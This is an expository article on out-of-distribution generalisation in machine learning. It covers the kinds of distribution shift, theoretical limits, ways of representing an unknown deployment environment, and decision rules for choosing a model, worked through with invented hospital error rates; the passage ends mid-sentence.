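# Out-of-distribution generalisation under varying knowledge of the deployment environment

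## Training data, deployment and what can be known about the gap

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to perform well on data that differ systematically from its training data. For example, one hospital might train a program to read mammograms, and another hospital with different scanners and patients might install it. Or a firm might train a car detector on city streets, and its customers might drive in the country. The model's builders usually know something about where it will be used. They may have a rough description, a folder of images without diagnoses, or a few hundred verified cases, but sometimes they have no information at all. The guarantees they can give about the model's performance there depend heavily on what they know.

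### Distributions, environments and risk

The *training distribution*, or source, $P$ is the probability distribution that generates the training examples. Each example pairs an input $X$, such as an image, with a label $Y$, such as "benign" or "malignant". The *target distribution* $Q$ generates the data the model receives in use. An *environment*, or domain, is a setting with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera site. *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a domain as a joint distribution over inputs and labels.

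The *risk* of a model $f$ in an environment is its expected loss there. For the target,

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a prediction. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, risk is simply the error rate.

A model's risk is defined only relative to an environment. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 36 of 78 masses were malignant in the test set from Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory University, and 447 of 449 in the iCAD dataset. A worthless model that calls every mass malignant would have an error rate of 54% on the Duke cases, 74% at Emory and 0.4% on iCAD.

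Builders cannot compute a risk exactly because they never have the whole distribution. Instead, they minimise the *empirical risk*, which is the average loss on the training examples, and assume that the training data and all later data are independent draws from one distribution (the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed"). Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that, under this assumption, the empirical risk converges to the true risk as the sample grows, so a model that does well on a large training set should do about as well in use.

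Without the assumption a second term appears. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes it as

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f),$$

where $\Delta$ is the price of changing distributions. Classical learning theory tells builders how far $R_P(f)$ can lie from the average training loss. It has no bearing on $\Delta$, which can be by far the larger term. In an early experiment that Zhou and colleagues recount, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to recognise people in one image collection, where its accuracy was 99.6%. On a second collection its accuracy was 11.8%.

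### Three kinds of shift

One can factor the joint distribution of inputs and labels as $P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, the frequency of inputs times the chance of each label given the input, or as $P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$, the frequency of labels times the distribution of inputs within each class. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor stays the same between training and deployment, and the breast-mass data can illustrate all of them.

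*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. Emory's patients tended to be younger than Duke's. If a mass of a given appearance in a woman of a given age is as likely to be malignant at Emory as at Duke, the difference in age is pure covariate shift, and the correct probabilities for Duke are also correct for Emory.

*Label shift* is a change in the class frequencies, $P(Y)$, while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. Medical papers call it prevalence shift. For example, malignant masses may look the same at every clinic but make up a larger share of masses at one. Label shift does change the correct answer for a given image. Suppose a certain appearance is four times as common among malignant masses as among benign ones (an invented figure). By Bayes' rule, a mass with that appearance is malignant with probability 77% at the Duke frequencies,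 59% at Emory's and 99.9% at iCAD's. A model that learned the Duke figure would overestimate the probability of malignancy at Emory.

*Concept shift* is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, and other parts of the distribution may change too. For example, one hospital might record a mass as malignant only after a biopsy, while another records the radiologist's opinion. Identical images can then have different labels, so a model that is perfect at one hospital makes errors at the other.

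Real sites rarely show only one kind of shift. The breast-mass comparison found differences in both patients and prevalence, and because iCAD does not report race, nobody can check how far its population differs in that respect. The definitions are also disputed. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the requirement that $P(Y\mid X)$ stay fixed under covariate shift, because an unmeasured factor can affect both the inputs and their relation to the outcome. Most earlier work keeps this requirement, and the theorems depend on it. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of concept shift, in which models of hospital occupancy became inaccurate when admissions moved sharply towards higher-risk patients. But a change in which patients are admitted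 also appears to be a change in inputs. Zhao warns that the most common mistake with all three kinds of shift is to name the shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable.

### Why low training risk implies nothing about an arbitrary target

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photo. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use this case to compare two models. The first always identifies the animal correctly. The second does so when the pixel is red but gives the opposite answer when it is yellow. The models agree on every training photo and would agree on any other photo with a red pixel, but the second is wrong whenever the pixel is yellow.

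The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a version of this puzzle in 1946. He defined "grue" as, roughly, green until some future date and blue afterwards, and pointed out that all the evidence that emeralds are green is equally evidence that they are grue. He argued that we cannot favour "green" just because it is simpler, since simplicity depends on the vocabulary one starts with. A speaker who grew up with "grue" would need a date to define "green". Aaronson and colleagues concede that nobody seriously expects a practical network to fail on the pixel, but they argue that the training data cannot be the reason. A preference built into the learning algorithm has to favour the right model.

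The general argument uses the *support* of a distribution, the set of inputs it can produce. Let $A$ be a set of inputs that never occur in training but make up a share $Q(A)$ of the target. Take two labelling rules that agree outside $A$ and give opposite labels on it. Both produce the same training data, so the algorithm returns the same model, which is wrong on each input in $A$ under one rule or the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least $Q(A)$, and one of them is at least $Q(A)/2$. If 30% of target inputs (an invented figure) never occurred in training, every algorithm would have an error rate of at least 15% under some possible labelling rule. Zhao gives a version of this proof. *Causality matters in medical imaging* draws the practical conclusion that learning from the training set is arguably pointless if one can assume nothing about how the data differ.

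Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that the problem remains even with only a few candidate models. Given any three different yes/no models over an infinite set of inputs, at least two must agree on each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training set contains only those inputs, no algorithm can tell that pair apart from it, however large it is. They give arithmetic as a familiar example, where a model can fit five-digit addition perfectly and still fail on six digits.

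### What coverage of the target buys

Yang and colleagues also prove that, under three assumptions, some finite number of training examples suffices for any given target distribution, error and confidence. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that the algorithm chooses from a finite list of models that includes the true labelling rule, and that the training distribution has *full support*, meaning that every input has a positive probability of appearing. The same number of examples suffices whichever model on the list is the true one.

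The proof is short. Any two models on the list disagree somewhere, and full support gives each region of disagreement a positive training probability. Call the smallest of these probabilities $\alpha$. With $M$ models, the chance that $n$ examples miss at least one region is at most

$$M(M-1)(1-\alpha)^n,$$

which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Once the sample has hit every region, only the true rule still fits. Finite need not mean affordable, though. As an illustration, with ten models and $\alpha = 0.001$ the formula asks for about 7,500 examples to reach 95% confidence; with $\alpha$ at one in a million it asks for about 7.5 million.

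Their companion theorem drops the assumption that the training distribution has full support but keeps it for the target. For any collection of at least three models, there is then a training distribution and a fixed error level $\epsilon$ such that, for every algorithm and sample size, the error exceeds $\epsilon$ with probability at least one half for some true rule in the collection. The training distribution can even be one that produces infinitely many different inputs. As before, the construction puts all the training probability on inputs where two models agree. The theorem shows only that such a distribution exists, not that every gap in coverage prevents generalisation. A gap does no harm if all plausible models agree on it, so the result depends on whether the training inputs include those that distinguish the models.

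Between full coverage and none lies the common case in which training examples of some type exist but are scarce. Aaronson and colleagues measure this with a quantity from earlier work on domain adaptation, the *weight ratio*:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \inf_{E:\,Q(E)\ge \epsilon} \frac{P(E)}{Q(E)}.$$

Here $E$ is any set of inputs, for instance those on which a model errs, and $\rho(\epsilon)$ is the smallest ratio of training probability to target probability among all sets with target probability at least $\epsilon$. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that very dense breast tissue appears in one training image in 1,000 and one target image in 10. A model that fails on exactly those images has a training risk of 0.1% and a target risk of 10%, and $\rho(0.1) = 0.01$ if no other such set has a smaller ratio. A small ratio means that an event that is rare in training can be much more common in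 the target. The measure compares the probabilities of whole sets of inputs, whereas the density ratio that weighting methods rely on compares probabilities input by input.

The ratio enters the sample size directly. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the collection of models, a standard measure of its flexibility: the largest number of inputs that the collection can label in every possible way. If the true rule is in the collection, then a training sample of order

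$$\frac{d}{\epsilon\,\rho(\epsilon)}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\,\epsilon\,\rho(\epsilon)}$$

suffices, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every model that fits the sample perfectly to have target error at most $\epsilon$. A ratio of 0.01 therefore raises the requirement somewhat more than a hundredfold. With countable inputs and full support the ratio is always above zero, because finitely many inputs carry nearly all of the target's probability and each of them has some probability in training. When the target contains a sizeable share of inputs that training could never produce, the ratio is zero and the bound is infinite. Aaronson and colleagues admit that this may well be the situation in most of the cases people care about.

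All these coverage results hold the labelling rule fixed between training and target. Against concept shift, even full support is no protection.

### Levels of knowledge

Builders therefore need an assumption or further information to fill the gap, and they differ in what they can supply. The table orders these cases from least to most knowledge of the deployment environment, using a new hospital as the example.

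| What the builders have | In the breast-imaging case | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the training data | Images and diagnoses from one hospital | How the new hospital differs |
| Several training environments | The same from five hospitals, with a record of which case came from where | Whether the new hospital differs in the ways these five do |
| The kind of change | A statement that only the share of malignant cases will differ | The size of the change, and whether the statement is true |
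| Unlabelled target inputs | Images from the new hospital, without diagnoses | Whether the same image still means the same diagnosis |
| A few target labels | Several dozen of those images with biopsy results | Rare cases and small differences between models |
| Many target labels | Thousands of images with biopsy results | Later changes at the same hospital |

*Domain generalisation* covers problems with several training environments and no target data, though Zhou and colleagues include a variant with a single training environment. The field began with sorting blood cells, where classifiers that worked on past patients failed on new ones. *Domain adaptation* applies when target data are available, usually as unlabelled inputs and sometimes with a few labels. With many target labels, the problem becomes ordinary supervised learning, since, as *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) observes, a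 learner with target data can always discard the source data.

The levels are not strictly ordered. More training environments may not help: Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, point out that if all the observed populations are identical and the new one is markedly different, observing many of them reveals no more about the new one than observing one. A correct description can also be more useful than a great many unlabelled inputs. In the red pixel example, a million unlabelled photos with yellow pixels would show that the pixel had changed, but without further assumptions they would not rule out either model, because none of them shows which prediction is right. A single true statement that the pixel has no bearing on the species would rule out the wrong model.

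Aaronson and colleagues prove a general form of this. Suppose the true rule depends on at most $k$ of $n$ features, and the algorithm considers only models that do the same. Then, up to logarithmic factors, $(d + k\log n)/\epsilon$ training examples are enough for target error at most $\epsilon$, where $d$ now bounds the VC dimension for any fixed choice of $k$ features. The algorithm needs no target data. The two distributions must match on the features that the true rule and the learned model use, but they may differ arbitrarily on the others. In the pixel case, $k$ is one, so the algorithm excludes the bad model, which uses two features. The guarantee would no longer apply if the true rule depended on the pixel.

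Target labels are the most direct evidence, and a single labelled photo with a yellow pixel would settle that case. But a small number of labels does not always help much. Dwork and colleagues study an algorithm that learns from several hospitals. At an unseen hospital, it must do nearly as well as the worst of the models that passed an error threshold at every training hospital. With no assumption relating the hospitals to each other, a labelled sample from the new hospital reduces the number of training examples needed in the worst case by at most a constant factor, until the sample reaches the order of $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted slack. With a sample of that size, the builders could train on the new hospital's data alone. For $d = 10$, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, that is roughly 5,000 labelled cases, constants aside. More precise answers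 are possible where covariate shift is known to hold. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) shows that the value of target labels then depends on how thinly the training distribution covers the regions where target inputs concentrate.

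## Three ways to represent an unknown deployment environment

Developers without labelled examples from the deployment environment still have to choose a model, and their choice depends on how they represent the environments where it might be used. They can predict one target distribution, list several possible ones, or list several and assign each a probability.

Suppose a company has trained four models to classify breast masses, expects to sell one of them to hospital A, B or C, and somehow knows how often each model would be wrong at each hospital. The numbers are invented.

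| | Error at A | Error at B | Error at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Model 2 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Model 3 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Model 4 | 35% | 35% | 30% |

### The three representations

A *single predicted target distribution* $\hat Q$ is one guess at the distribution of the deployment data. The builders choose the model with the lowest risk $R_{\hat Q}(f)$. If the company predicts that A will buy, it picks Model 1 and expects an error rate of 10%. If C buys instead, the error rate is 40%, a possibility that the single prediction does not represent. The i.i.d. assumption is the special case in which the predicted distribution equals the training distribution, $\hat Q = P$.

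A *candidate set* $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every target distribution that the builders regard as possible, but assigns them no probabilities. Here it is $\{Q_A, Q_B, Q_C\}$, so each model has three risks instead of one. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) mentions several ways to choose such a set: all distributions within a chosen distance of the training data, all mixtures of the training environments, or all distributions that certain interventions on a causal model would produce. Some definitions also require the set to be convex, that is, to contain every mixture of its members. For example, *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) assumes that the training and test distributions come from the same convex set. In the hospital example, a convex set would include the distribution for a hospital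 with half its patients from A's population and half from C's. Adding such mixtures never raises a model's worst risk, because its risk under a mixture is a weighted average of its risks at the hospitals.

A *distribution over environments* $\pi$ gives each possible environment a probability. The sales team might put A at 60%, B at 30% and C at 10%. Model 1's risk is then a random quantity, equal to 10%, 20% or 40% with those probabilities. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) suggests that in medical imaging $\pi$ could range over candidate hospitals, or over possible changes to one hospital's set-up. Its method assumes that the training hospitals and the future hospital are draws from the same $\pi$, so a model's risks at the training hospitals are evidence about its risk at the next one, even if nobody writes $\pi$ down.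 That assumption could easily fail for the company, since hospitals that share data with developers may differ from hospitals that buy software.

### Uncertainty that more data can reduce

In practice the company would have to estimate the error rates in the table. With 100 test cases from hospital A, an estimated error rate of 10% would have a standard error of 3 percentage points, which would fall to 0.3 points with 10,000 cases. Singh and colleagues call this uncertainty from limited data *data uncertainty*. They distinguish it from *generalisation uncertainty*, which comes from not knowing the deployment environment and which they claim collecting more data cannot reduce. A plainer name for generalisation uncertainty is "deployment uncertainty".

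Their claim is correct for data from the same environments. The table above has no data uncertainty, yet the company still cannot tell whether Model 1 or Model 2 will do better.

Eastwood and colleagues bound the error in estimating the risk level that a model stays below in a chosen share of environments. One term of the bound shrinks to zero as the number of samples per environment grows, but the other does so only as the number of environments grows. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many environments a learner must sample to find a model whose error is at most $\tau$ in nearly all environments, assuming that some available model achieves $\tau - \alpha$ in every one. Up to logarithmic factors, this number depends on the *domain shattering dimension*, which is the size of the largest group of environments such that, for any subset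 of the group, some model has error below $\tau-\alpha$ on the subset and above $\tau$ on the rest. The dimension is at most of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the collection of models. Extra cases from hospitals already in the sample do not count towards the number of environments required. Both results assume that the new hospital is drawn from the same $\pi$ as the old ones, so they do not cover a hospital of a kind that $\pi$ excludes.

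Data from the target can remove most of the uncertainty. Suppose the company knows that the buyer's share of malignant masses matches that of either the Duke test set (46%) or the Emory set (26%). If 25 of the buyer's first 50 biopsies are malignant, the company can be nearly certain that the Duke share is right, because that result is more than 500 times as probable at the Duke share as at the Emory share.

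So the claim is too strong in general, though it fits the situation Singh and colleagues have in mind. They describe an engineer who trains a model on data from European hospitals before anyone knows which doctors, inside or outside Europe, will use it, so there is no target to sample yet. They also count adversarial attacks as a source of generalisation uncertainty, and an attacker can change tactics after the builders have collected their data.

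### A candidate set gives only a partial ranking

With one predicted distribution, every model has one risk, so the company can rank all four. With a candidate set, the natural rule is that model $f$ ranks at least as high as model $g$ if

$$R_Q(f) \le R_Q(g) \quad \text{for every } Q \in \mathcal{Q}.$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a set of probabilities to a committee in which each member holds one of them. Under the rule above, the company may prefer one model to another only if the committee is unanimous. Model 3 ranks above Model 4 because it is better at A and B and equal at C. No other pair can be ranked. For example, Model 1 beats Model 3 at A and B but loses at C. Making the set convex would not change this, because a model that does at least as well as another at all three hospitals also does at least as well on every mixture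 of them.

The same thing happens with measured results. Singh and colleagues tested methods on images of coloured digits, where the model must separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and the relation between colour and label varies across eleven test environments. GroupDRO, which minimises the worst risk over training groups, had higher accuracy than another method, SD, in all eleven, so it ranks above SD. Ordinary training on the pooled data beat GroupDRO in five environments and lost in six. At one extreme, ordinary training had 96.1% accuracy and GroupDRO had 54.1%; at the other, they had 28.3% and 75.5%. Ranking these two methods requires a judgement about which environments matter.

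A small difference in a single environment can also stop the rule from ranking two methods. In the same results, the paper's own method had higher accuracy than the Inf-Task baseline in ten environments and was 0.2 points behind in the eleventh. Applied strictly, the rule therefore doesn't rank this pair either. Adding a candidate environment can remove a ranking but can never create one.

Having no ranking is different from being indifferent. If the company were indifferent between Models 1 and 3, any small improvement to Model 1 would make the company prefer it. But if engineers reduce Model 1's error at A from 10% to 9%, Model 1 is still worse at C, so the two remain unranked. The Encyclopedia uses this insensitivity to small improvements to show that incomparability and indifference lead to different behaviour.

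### Why equal probabilities do not express ignorance

If a company with no idea who will buy gives each hospital a probability of one third, Models 1 and 2 tie at an average error of 23.3%, Model 3 has 30% and Model 4 has 33.3%. The ranking is then complete apart from the tie, but the extra rankings come entirely from the assumed probabilities, since the company has learned nothing about the buyers.

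Those probabilities also depend on how the company lists the options. Suppose one trust owns B and C, and the company divides the probability equally between owners, then equally between each owner's hospitals. A now gets one half, and B and C get a quarter each. The average error of Model 1 falls to 20% and that of Model 2 rises to 27.5%. The company knows no more than before, but it now clearly favours Model 1. Singh and colleagues make the general point that a uniform distribution cannot represent ignorance about the options, because it is a precise judgement that they are equally likely. They cite the statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book developed the theory of imprecise probability.

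An experiment by Daniel Ellsberg illustrates the difference between a known chance and an unknown one. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If people simply maximise their expected winnings, the first preference requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires it to be less probable, so no single distribution allows both. A set of distributions can represent the difference between the two bets by giving red a probability of exactly one third and blue any probability from zero to two thirds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the alternative view that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having an advantage, and some experiments have found the pattern to be rarer than usually thought. Even so, a company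 that assigns a probability of one third to each colour doesn't record that only the chance of red is known.

### The objection that a distribution over environments collapses into one distribution

If the company does have real grounds for its probabilities, a different objection applies, which Singh and colleagues also take from Walley. They state it briefly, and the rough version below adds the steps they leave implicit.

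1. A probability is a disposition to act. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.4 will pay up to 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens.
2. The company has exact probabilities for which hospital will buy, and exact probabilities for the patients at each hospital.
3. To avoid bets that would lose money for certain, it must combine these by the rules of probability. If masses are malignant 50% of the time at A, 30% at B and 20% at C, and the sales team's probabilities are right, a ticket on "the next mass is malignant" is worth $0.6\times 50 + 0.3\times 30 + 0.1\times 20 = 41$ pence.
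4. The same calculation applies to every event involving the next patient. All the company's bets on that patient therefore follow from one distribution, the mixture $\bar Q = \sum_e \pi(e)\,Q_e$.
5. Choosing a model is a bet on the next patient.
6. The company therefore acts exactly as if it had predicted the single distribution $\bar Q$ from the start.

Singh and colleagues conclude that assuming a distribution over environments is equivalent to making the i.i.d. assumption in the first place.

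For average risk, the mathematics supports the objection. If $f$ is the same function in every environment, then

$$\sum_e \pi(e)\,R_{Q_e}(f) \;=\; \sum_e \pi(e)\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_e}[\ell(f(X),Y)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\bar Q}[\ell(f(X),Y)] \;=\; R_{\bar Q}(f).$$

The average of a model's risks is its risk under the mixture. With the sales team's probabilities, Model 1 has an average risk of $0.6\times 10 + 0.3\times 20 + 0.1\times 40 = 16\%$, which is also its error rate on a patient from a randomly drawn hospital. A company that cares only about this average can train in the ordinary way, using the distribution over environments $\pi$ just to set the proportions in which it pools its data.

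### What the mixture leaves out

Step 5 is the weak step because a hospital uses the model on a long run of patients, all from that hospital. Over 1,000 patients, Model 1 would make about 100 errors at A, 200 at B or 400 at C. If the patients were independent draws from the mixture, it would make about 160, give or take a dozen or so. When the hospital is unknown, the probability of an error on any one patient is the same in both cases, but the distribution of total errors over the run is different, so the equivalence with the i.i.d. assumption does not hold for the whole deployment.

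A single distribution could still describe the situation if it covered whole sequences of patients. *Do we need second-order probabilities?* (2008) presents a method for eliminating probabilities of probabilities for repeatable events without losing information, but concludes that such probabilities remain useful because two-level models are closer to how people think. That seems right for the company, whose staff can discuss which hospital will buy far more easily than they can discuss a distribution over sequences of a thousand patients.

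The difference between a patient and a run matters first when we care how risk is spread across hospitals. As Dwork, Hu and Shao point out, an average error of 25% can come from a model that is perfect in three quarters of environments and always wrong in the rest. A model with 25% error in every environment has the same risk under the mixture. Rules based on the worst case, a quantile or the average of the worst outcomes can distinguish the two models.

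Such rules can also choose a model that is not the best under any mixture. Model 3 has the lowest worst-case error in the table, 30% against 40% for Models 1 and 2. But under any fixed probabilities for the three hospitals, at least one of Models 1 and 2 has a risk of 25% or less, because the two models' errors average 25% at A, 20% at B and 25% at C. Model 3 has a risk of 30% under every mixture, so it can never come first. Singh and colleagues claim in an appendix that every way of combining risks corresponds to a weighted average, but the theorem they rely on applies only to linear combinations. Taking the maximum is not linear, because it puts all the weight on C for Model 1 and all the weight on A for Model 2.

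The company would still need $\pi$ and the separate distributions if it included its dislike of bad hospitals in the loss, as a defender of the objection could suggest. It might, for instance, treat the harm as far greater once a hospital's error rate passes 35%, and it would then be maximising an ordinary expected value again. But this harm depends on each hospital's error rate, which cannot be calculated from the mixture alone.

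The mixture argument also assumes that the model is the same function of the image everywhere. A model that also receives information about its environment, such as a batch of unlabelled images from the new hospital, can make different predictions for the same image at different hospitals. Suppose a certain kind of image is malignant 80% of the time at hospital A and 20% at hospital C, and the two hospitals are equally likely. Under the mixture the chance is 50%, so a model that receives only the image is wrong half the time. A model that can identify the hospital from the batch is wrong 20% of the time.

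Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, prove the general result. Let $M$ be the information about the environment. The lowest possible risks satisfy

$$R^*_{\text{pool}} \;\ge\; R^*_{\text{informed}} \;\ge\; R^*_{\text{full}},$$

for predictors that use the input alone, the input and $M$, and the input and the exact environment. Suppose that, whatever the input and $M$, the most probable label leads the next by at least $\gamma$. Suppose also that two independent draws of $M$ for the same input call for different predictions with probability at least $\epsilon$. Then the informed predictor's advantage over the pooled one is at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. In the hospital example $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, which guarantees 15 percentage points, while the actual advantage is 30. If the best prediction for each input is the same in every environment,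 the advantage is zero.

Their experiments include both situations. In the Amazon reviews dataset, the task is to predict a star rating, and each reviewer is an environment. Adding 20 unlabelled reviews by the same person raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%, a small gain, about the size of the reported uncertainty in the 72.2% figure. On sentiment labels from many annotators, adding each annotator's demographic profile raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. This large gain deserves some caution, because another method that also uses such profiles reached only 54.2%. Another task was to recognise the same seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where the style does not change the correct label. Adding a description of the style made no difference there with the larger version of CLIP, a pretrained image model.

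### From one likely environment to many possible ones

The three representations are special cases of a wider range of representations, which differ in how many environments the builders consider possible and how concentrated their belief is among those environments.

| | Belief concentrated on one | Belief spread out | No probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few environments** | A has all but signed, and B is the fallback | A, B and C have made equally serious enquiries | A, B and C are the only licensed buyers, and nobody has asked about their plans |
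| **Many environments** | A has all but signed, but might resell to any hospital | The buyer will be a random hospital from a national register | Anyone in the world can download the model |

The dimensions are separate because different ways of comparing models depend on different dimensions. Suppose the company adds one more hospital to the candidate set, gives it a probability of one in a thousand, and scales down the other probabilities to match. No model's average error can change by more than 0.1 percentage points. But the new hospital could remove the only ranking in the candidate set, between Models 3 and 4, and could change which model has the best worst case. If the company has nearly closed a deal with A, the same beliefs could therefore lead to a sensible choice when it compares averages and a very cautious one when it compares worst cases.

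The column without probabilities means that the company has not said how concentrated its belief is. If belief were as spread out as possible, that would be the uniform distribution again. Cattaneo, in *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning*, describes an intermediate case, a 1982 proposal by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin that attaches a measure of reliability to each distribution in a set. The plain set is the case where all the distributions are equally reliable. Cattaneo objects that the measure has no clear interpretation. *Processing unreliable judgements with an imprecise hierarchical model* (2002) allows imprecision at both levels, so a builder can give bounds where exact probabilities would be guesswork.

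Bounds can be enough to rank models without an exact probability for any hospital. Suppose the sales team will say only that A is at least as likely to buy as not. The company can then rank one model above another if its average error is at least as low under every $\pi$ that gives A a probability of at least one half. The least favourable such $\pi$ for Model 1 splits the probability equally between A and C. Model 1's average error is then 25%, the same as Model 2's and below the 30% of Model 3 and the 32.5% of Model 4. Each comparison is at least as favourable to Model 1 under every other permitted $\pi$, so Model 1 ranks at least as high as all the others.

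## Choosing one model for several possible environments

A candidate set often doesn't determine how the best models rank against each other, but a company that sells one product has to pick one of them. The example below uses invented numbers for three models, P, Q and R, in three possible environments. These letters do not denote distributions here.

| | Error in A | Error in B | Error in C |
|---|---|---|---|
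| Model P | 4% | 10% | 40% |
| Model Q | 10% | 12% | 22% |
| Model R | 18% | 18% | 18% |

P has the lowest error in A and B, R has the lowest in C, and Q is second in all three. No model is at least as good as another in every environment, so the candidate set alone is not enough to rank them.

### Five rules

Let $R_e(f)$ be the risk of model $f$ in environment $e$, with $\pi(e)$ the environment's probability, as before.

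The rule of *lowest expected risk* minimises the average, weighted by probability:

$$\min_f \sum_e \pi(e)\,R_e(f).$$

If the three environments are equally likely, Q has an expected error of 14.7% and the other two models have 18%, so the company picks Q. According to Eastwood and colleagues, domain generalisation began with this rule of choosing the model with the lowest expected error.

The rule of *lowest worst-case risk* needs a list of environments but no probabilities:

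$$\min_f \max_e R_e(f).$$

If the company chooses the model with the lowest worst-case error, it will pick R, whose worst error is 18%, compared with 22% for Q and 40% for P. It would still pick R if R's error were 21% in every environment. It would then be accepting 11 more errors per hundred patients in A and 9 more in B than with Q, to avoid one error per hundred in C.

A *quantile* of risk is the level that a model stays at or below with a chosen probability $\alpha$:

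$$q_\alpha(f) = \min\{t : \Pr_{e\sim\pi}(R_e(f)\le t)\ge \alpha\}.$$

With equal weights and $\alpha = 2/3$, the quantile is 10% for P, 12% for Q and 18% for R, so the lowest-quantile rule selects P. It would still select P if P were wrong about every patient in C.

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, does take account of how bad the bad cases are. It is the average risk over the worst share $1-\lambda$ of environments:

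$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda(f) = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\int_\lambda^1 q_u(f)\,du.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, CVaR is the expected risk, and as $\lambda$ approaches 1 it becomes the worst-case risk. With equal weights, minimising CVaR selects Q when $\lambda$ is below 4/9 and R when it is above, but never P.

The last rule compares each model with the best one available in the same environment:

$$\min_f \max_e \Big[R_e(f) - \min_g R_e(g)\Big].$$

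The number in brackets is the model's regret. In environments A, B and C, P's regrets are 0, 0 and 22 points, Q's are 6, 2 and 4, and R's are 14, 8 and 0. Q has the lowest worst-case regret, at 6 points, so it is the choice under the *minimax regret* rule.

| Rule (equal weights where it needs them) | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | 18.0 | 14.7 | 18.0 | Q |
| Worst-case risk | 40 | 22 | 18 | R |
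| Two-thirds quantile | 10 | 12 | 18 | P |
| CVaR, worst two thirds | 25 | 17 | 18 | Q |
| CVaR, worst third | 40 | 22 | 18 | R |
| Worst-case regret | 22 | 6 | 14 | Q |

The quantile rule and CVaR disagree most sharply at $\alpha = \lambda = 2/3$, where the quantile rule picks P and CVaR picks R. The quantile rule is reasonable if the company will check its model at each site and withdraw it where it does badly, because few patients will then experience P's 40% error rate. Without such checks, ignoring C is hard to justify.

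Finding the worst environment is easy when the candidates are in a short list, but it requires a search when they are defined by assumptions. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) trains a neural network to do this search over every target environment compatible with a set of causal assumptions. Of the three classifiers in its first experiment, two kept their good training performance in all such targets, while the third had an error rate of 90% in the worst one.

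### What it is worth to learn the environment first

Suppose the company assigns probability $p$ to A and splits the rest equally between B and C. The expected errors, in percentage points, are then $25-21p$ for P, $17-7p$ for Q and 18 for R. Q beats R at every $p$, and P beats Q once $p$ exceeds 4/7, or about 57%.

If the company could find out the environment before choosing, it would use P in A and B and R in C, for an expected error of $14-10p$. The value of finding out is the difference between this figure and the expected error of the best single choice:

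$$V = \min_f \sum_e \pi(e)R_e(f) \;-\; \sum_e \pi(e)\min_f R_e(f).$$

| Probability of A | Best single choice | Its expected error | Expected error if the environment is known | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Q | 14.7% | 10.7% | 4.0 points |
| 4/7 | P or Q | 13.0% | 8.3% | 4.7 points |
| 0.8 | P | 8.2% | 6.0% | 2.2 points |

Knowing the environment would prevent about 47 errors per thousand patients at $p = 4/7$, where the choice between P and Q is hardest and the information is most valuable. In errors per hundred patients, its value rises as $3+3p$ up to that point and falls as $11(1-p)$ after it. At $p=0.8$ the information is less valuable because the company would usually be right to choose P without it.

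Learning the environment is never worth more than 6 points, whatever the probabilities. Its value $V$ equals the expected regret of the best single choice, and Q's regret is never above 6 points. The highest value $V$ reaches is 5.5 points, when A has probability 3/4 and C has probability 1/4. P and Q also tie at those probabilities.

Information about the environment is useful only if it helps determine whether the environment is C. Telling A from B doesn't help, because P is the best model in both. If the three environments are equally likely, a check for C that is right 90% of the time in each environment adds 2.5 points on average, compared with 4.0 for a perfect check.

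Zhu and colleagues prove a related limit for a single classifier that receives information about the environment as an extra input. Its advantage over the best classifier without that information cannot exceed the probability that the two give different predictions.

### Regret when some environments are harder than others

Worst-case risk and worst-case regret differ most when no model can do well in some environment. Suppose the label in environment $e$ is a number equal to $f_e(X)$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma_e^2$. Under squared error, a model's risk is

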